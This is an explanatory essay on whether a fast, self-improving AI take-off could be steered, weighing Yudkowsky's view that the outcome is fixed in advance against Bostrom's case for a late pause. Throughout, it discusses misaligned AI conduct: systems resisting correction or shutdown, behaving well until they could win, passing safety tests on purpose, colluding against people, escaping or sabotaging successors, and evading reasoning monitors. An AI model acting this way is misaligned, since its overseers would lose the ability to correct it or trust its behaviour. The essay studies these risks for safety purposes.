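# Whether a fast AI take-off can be steered once it has started

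## What a fast take-off is and what steering it would mean

In a fast AI take-off, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond human ability in months or less. The usual account of how this could happen is that AI systems take over AI research, so that each generation brings the next one sooner. No such take-off has happened as of December 2026, but AI systems already do a good part of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating this research.

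Whether people, or AI systems working for them, could still influence a take-off after it began determines when effort is worthwhile. If nobody can steer a take-off in progress, then the safety research, laws and agreements between rivals all have to be ready beforehand, by a date nobody knows. If steering stays possible, governments and companies can delay some of the more burdensome measures until the signs are clear, and they will choose better because they will know more. Chan and colleagues hold a view in between, which implies that waiting is a mistake even though steering is possible. In their view, events would move too fast for normal policymaking, so people could steer only with tools they had prepared in advance, and the window for action may close once the process begins.

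### The self-improvement loop

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was already raising the steering problem in this proviso, which people often drop when they repeat the passage, though Vinge (1993) kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

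Chan and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as a growing workforce, rather than the single machine Good pictured. First, AI systems that get better and faster at AI research increase the effective number of researchers. Second, that larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

The first step could be very big. OpenAI alone has enough compute (the hardware that trains and runs AI systems) to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level systems that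 need about as much compute to run as today's. Research output also would not grow in proportion to the number of researchers, since many would duplicate each other's work and some problems have to wait for the answers to others.

In the second step, better AI can strengthen the workforce by needing less compute, so that the same chips run more copies, or by being more capable, so that each copy does better research.

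Many technologies help to make their own successors without improving explosively. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. How much a technology speeds up its own improvement depends on how much of the work it does. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace 2014), a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses Google as an example. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching the web, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a difference to notice. If an AI system does nearly all the research, however, an improvement to it speeds up nearly all of the next project.

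Even then, an intelligence explosion is not certain, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loop can fizzle out if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if research comes to depend on something the AI systems cannot supply, such as more compute for experiments.

The prospects for steering depend heavily on whether the loop runs through software or hardware. Software advances are better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research, and a company can put the improved system back to work on research almost immediately. Hardware advances wait for factories and data centres, which take years to build, so a hardware loop would leave time to steer, and outsiders could see the building sites. A software loop could run inside a single company on chips it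 already owns, possibly without anyone outside knowing. It would still take some time, because training a leading model can take three months or more, although developers can avoid part of that wait by improving a model they have already trained. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, is neglected but pivotal to how any explosion would unfold.

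### How fast is "fast"?

Bostrom sorted take-offs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, because duration limits which responses are feasible. In Grace's summary, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. States can negotiate a treaty during a slow take-off, but only safeguards already in place could have any effect during one that lasts days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

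Usage has changed since then. "Fast" can now mean months or less, which includes the quicker part of Bostrom's moderate class, and a take-off of minutes to days is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months. Other writers define speed by the shape of the growth curve. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output took about 15 years to double when the economist Robin Hanson wrote about the subject in 2008, so even Christiano's slow take-off would be a drastic change. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies too. Some economists use it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances compressed into months or less.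 The second meaning is the useful one here, because human institutions would be in trouble long before capabilities became infinite.

The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to illustrate the difference between gradual and slow. The mountain's face is continuous, with no point much higher than the one a millimetre away, but one still would not want to ski down it. A gradual start gives warning, but people also need enough time to act on it.

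### When a take-off has started

There is no agreed point at which a take-off starts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed in a research note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to describe any help AI gives to AI research, which would put the start in the past. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and places that in the future. Bostrom's marker, the "crossover", falls between the two. It is the point beyond which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it.

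Cunningham and colleagues propose a fourth test, self-sustaining acceleration, which is met when AI systems can keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. This is probably the most useful of the four tests for the question of steering, because it bears directly on what it would take to slow progress. Below the threshold, a freeze on hiring and new chips would slow progress over time. Above it, progress would keep accelerating through the freeze, and slowing it would require restricting the research itself or taking compute away. The acceleration could still end after crossing the threshold, because the strength of the feedback can change.

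By this test, Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it. They used a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, according to which acceleration sustains itself if a one-unit gain on a standard index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. The recent productivity gain per unit was about 9% and rising.

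Later evidence suggests the gap has narrowed. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, based on the company's latest filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic has passed its own warning line of two years of progress in one. But that line measures speed, and Anthropic's compute was growing the whole time, so crossing it does not show that the acceleration would continue if inputs stopped growing.

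The last chance to change course may come before or after the take-off starts, on any of these definitions. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, noted that people usually treat the first superintelligent systems as the point of no return, but suggested that an explosion might be unavoidable well before then, because technology and market forces are so hard to resist politically. The last chance could also come after the start, if people were still able to slow or stop the acceleration for some months after it began.

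### What there is to steer

The most obvious thing to steer is the pace. A government could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or a developer could hold back its next model until the monitoring works. The direction of research can also be steered. At any pace, somebody decides how much of the automated workforce studies alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend) or neglected diseases, and how much works on increasing capabilities.

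The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. So it matters a lot whether safeguards against misuse come before or after models that can help design a pathogen. The order may matter less in computer security, because attacks and defences are both software and can both move quickly. Bostrom's general rule is "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) found the rule hard to disagree with, but found little in Bostrom's book on which technologies to favour or how to do it. A fast take-off would make this harder, because there would be less time to find out which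 technologies are dangerous and which are protective.

A take-off could also change who holds power. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, or a few people might use secret access to the best systems against the institutions meant to keep them in check. Either could happen even if the AI systems did exactly what they were told. Finally, adaptation would leave the take-off unchanged and prepare society for it with emergency plans, medical defences and institutions that can decide faster.

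Success on one of these can make another worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed brake could let a government slow every company except one it favours, which would slow the take-off but worsen the distribution of power. Even if nobody could slow a take-off, developers might still be free to choose what their AI researchers worked on.

### Control, influence and manageable change

People who argue about whether a take-off "can be steered" often have different standards in mind. Some mean control, which is choosing the outcome, while others mean influence, which is shifting the odds. A third standard is that the change is manageable, meaning that people can notice and correct errors before they become permanent, either because the change is slow enough or because they have prepared well enough.

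Driving illustrates the difference between control, influence and manageability. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the recent speed-up to giving someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour a car that can do 200, and describes the company's policy as driving at 90. In this analogy, control would be a guarantee of arriving, which no driver has at any speed, and influence is what the wheel and pedals provide. The drive is manageable if the driver sees a stalled lorry in time to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 132 feet at 60 miles an hour before touching the brake, 198 feet at 90, and 440 feet at 200. At 200, the driver may hit the lorry even if the wheel and pedals work perfectly.

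A driver can restore the margin by slowing down, but also by using better headlights or having the road cleared. Preparation can likewise substitute for a slower take-off, up to a point. The comparison makes steering a take-off look easier than it is, because the driver has no rivals racing alongside and the car's engine does not redesign itself on the way.

People can have enormous influence over a take-off they can't manage. For example, a developer who has one chance to set the goals of a system that will design all its successors may have more influence than anyone in history, but no way to fix a mistake.

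There are four broad views on how much of this is achievable. The first is that what people build and decide before a take-off settles its outcome, because soon after it begins they will be able to do little but watch. The second, Amodei's, is that developers can slow down at the decisive stage and use the time they gain to make their systems safe. The third, set out in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that events will move too fast for slow trial and error, but that advance preparation and the labour of aligned AI could keep the change manageable. The fourth is that practical limits will hold down the pace. One reason, which Salvaggio (2026) gives in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that AI systems have improved most at tasks a computer can grade, such as coding, which does not mean they are gaining the other abilities they would need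 to improve themselves exponentially.

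## The view that the outcome is fixed before the take-off begins

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set out an early version of this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected machines of greater than human intelligence to start "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps to the surprise of the researchers who set it off. He considered several ways to prevent or contain this and thought they would all fail. Laws against building such machines would fail because automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Locking the machine up would fail because it would think too fast. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. Each minute for the guards would give the prisoner almost two years to think up advice that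 sounds helpful and happens to lead to release. Building rules into the machine's mind would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

Even so, Vinge thought people could influence a take-off, but only before it began. He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanches, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

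### Four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since developed a much fuller argument, which he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, brought to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main premises are:

1. Once AI systems drive AI research, events move faster than people can make decisions and act on them.
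2. A capable system with the wrong goals resists correction.
3. Each system shapes its successor, so later systems inherit early flaws.
4. There is no second attempt, because a bad enough failure leaves nobody in a position to try again.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, derives the speed of a take-off from what he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. These returns are how much more or better thinking an AI system gains, in each round of self-improvement, from the thinking it devotes to improving itself. If the returns fall quickly from round to round, the process dies out. If they hold up, growth is steady, like that of the world economy. If they are large and the rounds are short, growth is explosive.

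He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised that number to 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Over those 14 doublings the count grew about 16,000-fold, at a manageable pace. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the number had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

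Whether anyone can react depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it yields. Fermi also knew in advance roughly what the pile would do, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands thinking machines well enough to make that sort of calculation. He offered the reactor as a simple case to start from, not as evidence that AI will behave the same way.

His evidence for high returns comes partly from evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to produce. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in the brain itself, as an AI system could in its own code, which can change quickly. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, so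 a system would do better to keep improving its software than to wait a year for a new factory that multiplied its power by a hundred.

This is all rather indirect, and Yudkowsky admitted that the short version of the evolutionary comparison is heavily simplified. He was also very unsure how long it would take to get from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, which he thought might be seconds, days, months or years.

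### Resistance, inheritance and the single attempt

As Yudkowsky noted, the reactor comparison fails in one important way. Uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out, but an AI system with goals might, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without somebody changing the goal halfway. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. It doesn't require hostility to people, though it does require that a very capable system could have goals its makers would dislike. On that point, Yudkowsky cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, among other works, for the claim that possible minds include intelligent agents with almost any goal.

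The same reasoning supports the inheritance premise. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips would not rewrite itself to pursue something else, because it would then make fewer paperclips, and it would have the same reason to give its successors that goal. A system that started with good goals would preserve those too, so the premise makes the first system's goals more important without implying that the outcome will be bad.

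This view is also less secure than it looks, because an AI that wants to pass on its goals may be unable to. In 2013 Yudkowsky treated faithful self-modification as something designers would have to achieve. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable turns on people after a self-modification leaves it very unlike the system its makers had tested, so the danger comes from changes between versions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) argues that building one benevolent AI is much easier than ensuring that a competing swarm of them will only ever build benevolent successors. If goals drift like this, early flaws and virtues alike might disappear, and nothing people do beforehand would settle the outcome.

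The essay is mostly about having only one attempt. Yudkowsky's best example is the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could repair it in person, so NASA's engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No further update could get through, and NASA never regained contact. A system for correcting mistakes is a great help, but a mistake can destroy that system too, and the same could happen to an off switch or a monitoring program for AI.

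People often take the premise to mean that developers can learn nothing from earlier, weaker systems, but Yudkowsky's point is that what they learn may not be enough. NASA had learned a lot from earlier probes when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, and it still lost the craft three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, which ground tests would not have reproduced exactly.

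### Which conclusion needs which premise

A fast take-off would leave people too little time to intervene by themselves, but obedient AI systems could still carry out people's wishes at machine speed, so speed alone would not fix the outcome.

A flawed system's ability to resist correction does not depend on the speed of the take-off. Once it was strong enough to defeat attempts to correct it, people could not repair it even if they had decades. If a failure on this scale also leaves no second attempt, safety measures have to work the first time, even in a slow take-off.

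The broadest conclusion is that the goals of the first strongly self-improving system mostly determine the long-run future. This depends on both the resistance and inheritance assumptions. It also assumes, though the list above doesn't include this, that one system, or several with the same flaw, gets too far ahead for anyone else to stop.

### Settle the goals first, or do not start

People who accept the argument have drawn two practical conclusions from it. In 2013 Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's goals must be right before the take-off begins. He thought it possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to choose an AI's preferences and keep them stable while it improved itself. He thought a simple instruction such as "make humans happy" would not be enough, because human values are too complicated to compress into one.

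Yudkowsky later concluded that nobody would be ready in time. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) noted that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. If safety needs 30 years and superintelligence may arrive sooner, it is sensible not to start. The 2025 book therefore calls for a worldwide halt under international treaties. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarises the proposed halt as immediate, verifiable and full-scale.

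The estimate of whether the designers would be ready is mainly what changed between 2013 and 2025, so the case for a halt depends on how badly current alignment methods work as well as on the four premises. The book's central warning, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas page, applies to anyone who builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", so better techniques could in principle make it safe to begin.

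Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban. If he was right, people can't choose whether a take-off begins and can only choose its initial conditions.

### Would one project leave the world behind?

In a long exchange with Yudkowsky on their blog in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the assumption that one project gets far ahead of everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the exchange, begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

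Hanson thought that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought a few more key insights would have made little difference, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools.

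Hanson argued that a leader's advantage shrinks when information leaks and when competitors share standards or depend on one another for supplies. He argued that it grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The transitions to farming and industry had much less lopsided outcomes than some earlier transitions, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

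Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list but added to it. His most relevant addition is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his team, but the people using them had the same brains as before. Early humans pulled steadily away from chimpanzees because improvements to the human brain could not spread to chimpanzees. AI projects with secret methods and very different code might be nearly as unable to copy one another. Hanson also compared minds to cities, which improve best gradually because they have so many interdependent parts. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and answers, includes the reply that no single breakthrough is necessary if an AI system can make thousands of small improvements quickly.

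The size of a lead depends partly on the speed of the take-off, so the two disputes are hard to separate. Suppose one project is seven days ahead. If capabilities double every three months, its advantage is about 5%, which rivals can tolerate, but if they double every day, it is 128 times as capable as its rivals. Yudkowsky imagined a week's lead growing in this way until the leader could restrict or shut down its competitors.

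Automated research also weakens the lesson from Engelbart. His team was small, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a company could have the equivalent of millions of AI researchers, which would give it a large community of tool builders of its own. It could also run the loop without outsiders knowing, so less would leak. Hanson's argument is much stronger if several companies reach this point at about the same time, since each would then have a similar workforce.

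Even if Hanson is right, people might not be able to steer the take-off. He expected an economy of machine intelligences to double in size every month to year, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a take-off spread across the whole world could end with a lot of trade and no global coordination. There would be no single project that a government could slow down. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky also argues that many AIs would not keep one another in check if nobody knows how to align any of them, because they could strike a bargain among themselves that leaves people out. This argument works only if all the powerful systems are misaligned, since an aligned one could bargain on people's behalf. Hanson's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that the first system's goals determine the outcome, but it does much less to weaken the claim that people would lose control.

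### Would weaker systems give enough warning?

Many critics accept that there may be only one chance with superintelligence, but expect a long series of less dangerous systems first. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion under *Irretrievability* that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can reduce it substantially by working with the weaker systems they already have. They can study how those systems go wrong, strengthen society's defences and use the systems for alignment research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems and how closely these resemble the stronger ones.

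MIRI replies that the intermediate stage will probably be short. In *The Problem*, a summary of its case, MIRI points out that AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals in board games and protein structure prediction before going far beyond it. These are narrow tasks, though, and general research ability may well rise less abruptly. A critic commenting on *The Problem* objects that the case relies heavily on a very fast take-off, and that three years of work on nearly human-level systems would make it much more complicated to judge whether AI would take over.

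Yudkowsky has a better reply, which does not depend on how fast the take-off is. Lending someone ten dollars won't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they know that ten isn't worth stealing. Similarly, a weak AI system that reasons correctly will realise that it could not win a conflict with people, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the period in which people survive a failure Before, and the period in which a failure kills them After. Safety measures have to work After, although all the experiments happen Before. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the argument adds that the lessons must still carry over even if the transition is gradual.

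Yudkowsky uses the French defeat of 1940 as an example of a gradual failure. France had spent years building the Maginot Line of forts, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its commanders thought an invading army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give them time to move troops there. The French could watch the German battalions cross the border one after another, but still had no time to learn what was wrong with their defences and rebuild them.

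These examples show that learning from easier cases can fall short, but not how far short it will fall with AI. Both sides in the discussion of *Irretrievability* recognise that this is a question of degree. Developers can also ask today's AI systems to test and study the next ones, a possible source of help that the examples lack. NASA could not ask Viking 1 to inspect the Mars Observer. Yudkowsky mocks this idea by imagining French generals who kidnap a German infant and raise him to explain how to beat Germany, and then says that the difficulties would need an essay of their own. He therefore leaves what may be the critics' strongest point largely unanswered.

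Another commenter notes that it is unclear which step is the critical attempt. It could be the first time AI systems would be able to take over if they all conspired, the decision to hand safety research over to AI systems, or the superintelligence those systems eventually build. If it is the handover, lessons from the systems people have tested only have to apply to somewhat more capable ones, which is a much smaller jump than from today's systems to superintelligence.

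### Influence that comes earlier

On this view, a more explosive take-off makes early choices matter more. Yudkowsky wrote that larger returns on reinvestment mean more "policy-dependent variance", so the result depends more on what people did beforehand.

Vinge conceded that the right choices may not be clear, just as it may not be clear how best to nudge an avalanche. One path he favoured was to make people more capable through closer teamwork between humans and computers, such as by letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments. In *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) thought that planning a complete solution in advance was probably too hard because people did not yet know enough. He suggested improving how well informed, coordinated and technically prepared people will be when they face the problem. He left open whether they could contain an explosion in its early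 stages.

That possibility matters because the point of no return may come some time after the take-off starts. People lose the ability to correct AI systems when the systems become strong enough to stop them, and the premises about resistance and the single attempt apply only from then on. If that happens within days of the start, the outcome is, for practical purposes, fixed before the take-off begins. If it takes two years, people have two more years to set the initial conditions, with more capable AI to study and work with. Only the speed premise rules out such a long gap, and in 2013 Yudkowsky himself thought the passage to superintelligence might take years. Someone could accept his other three premises and still see good reason to slow down partway through.

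## The view that developers can slow down at the decisive stage

People who want to stop AI development now and people who want to slow it later often agree about the dangers but disagree about when a month of delay would do the most good. Those who favor slowing later argue that safety researchers can learn far more from a system that can take over AI research than from its weaker predecessors, and that such a system can help with the safety work. On this view, an earlier delay has the same drawbacks but does less for safety. A late slowdown might also last only months or a few years, which companies and governments may find easier to accept than a ban with no end date.

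Bostrom makes this case in the most detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He summarizes it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and then be ready to pause before scaling it up and deploying it fully.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette. The patient could die on the operating table, but may have only months to live without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and the people alive today will still die eventually if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. He thinks one with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

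He starts with a simple test. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years. That is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. At 98% it is worth only 28.

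This result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the risk would have to be below a third. The threshold also depends on how long a person would otherwise live. With 1,400 years, it is 99.3% for someone who has ten years left and 95.7% for someone who has 60. The old and the ill therefore have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

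### How long to wait

The simple test compares launching today with never launching, but developers could also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore works out how long a wait would be worthwhile.

In his model, each year of waiting carries about a 1-in-40 chance of dying before the launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting for the first year takes 5 percentage points off the risk. The cost is a 2.5% chance of missing a launch that had only an even chance of success, which is equivalent to about 1.25 points, so it is better to wait. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and people who die waiting miss a launch that was more likely to succeed. The gain and the cost balance after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. The general formula is

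t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t is the best wait in years, p is the risk today, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The rate r measures how quickly research reduces the risk: if it removes a share g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. For a risk today of 50%, the formula gives these results:

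| Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is finished soon.

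If research removes 10% of the risk a year, launching at the "best" time in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still carries almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. A more elaborate version of the paper's model discounts future years by 3% a year, treats life after AGI as twice as good and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. With the same 10% reduction, the risk at launch in that version is 20.6%.

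### Why a late pause may be worth more

Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic to assume, as the analysis has so far, that a year of safety research is equally productive whenever it happens. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which algorithms will matter. Once it exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for the ways it fails and use it to do safety research. He expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

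In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A risk of 20% would fall to 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years, but only to about 8% after 6.3 years. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. If it starts at 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

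These pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of research drops. The model therefore shows what would follow from a windfall, but gives no evidence that one will occur.

Some evidence comes from *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely intertwined with progress in AI itself. For example, OpenAI looks for bad intentions in the reasoning its models write out before they answer, which was possible only once reasoning models existed. But he also reports that this check is becoming less reliable as the models improve. The systems most worth studying may also be the hardest to understand, which would reduce the windfall.

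If developers can also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model is often to hurry. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk is 20%. The best plan in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is then to build it immediately, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. If the risk is 80%, the best plan is to launch two or three years later than otherwise. So someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could accept the whole model and still reject the paper's advice to be "swift to harbor".

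The length of a pause could also depend on safety test results. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, and each test fails with a probability equal to that risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails. When AGI is available immediately, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. But the model assumes that a dangerous system can't pass on purpose. Yudkowsky's comparison with a ten-dollar loan suggests that one might, and its passes would then shorten the pause when people most needed a long one.

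Another problem is that Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, a simplification he acknowledges. In a software-driven take-off, the acceleration comes from research inside the company, which can continue before any release. An unreleased system might also escape or sabotage its successors. A pause that kept the system from customers would therefore miss much of the danger unless it also limited what the system did inside the company.

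### Whose years count

The model includes only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this especially strange from Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Extinction would deprive all of them of a life, but in the model it is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not think this is the right moral view, all things considered, but that he considers it one part of a reasonable view and thinks its implications are worth working out. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there will be any.

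Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of 8.8 years, a 32% risk at launch and a life expectancy of 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

Other critics object to trading lives this way at all. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also pass the simple test, though almost everyone would find it monstrous. He replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology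 go ahead, and that equal chances can still lead to very unequal outcomes. This is a fair defence of the test, but if a gain in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, the waits that maximise life expectancy in the model aren't necessarily the right ones either.

Surgeons also ask their patients for consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should get agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom has answered a similar objection by saying that his analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it. In practice, though, he expects that company leaders or policymakers, who are a small minority of the people at risk, may decide on the pause.

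People might also live much longer without superintelligence. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI was available, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would lengthen from 6.3 to 18 years. Bostrom includes this case but does not estimate how likely it is.

These objections favour a longer wait or a lower acceptable risk, and they undermine the advice to hurry towards AGI. They weaken the argument for pausing late much less, because a month of delay that removes more risk is worth more whether or not one counts future people.

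### How a pause could backfire

In the model, waiting can only reduce the risk, but a real pause might increase it. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, a pause could come too early, seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters, or it could never end.

A pause could also lead to a larger jump later, often called an overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, which together would normally allow training runs to become ten times as powerful each year. When the ban ends, a company can make a hundredfold jump at once. Without the ban, it would have taken two tenfold steps, and people would have had time in between to find problems and get used to the intermediate systems.

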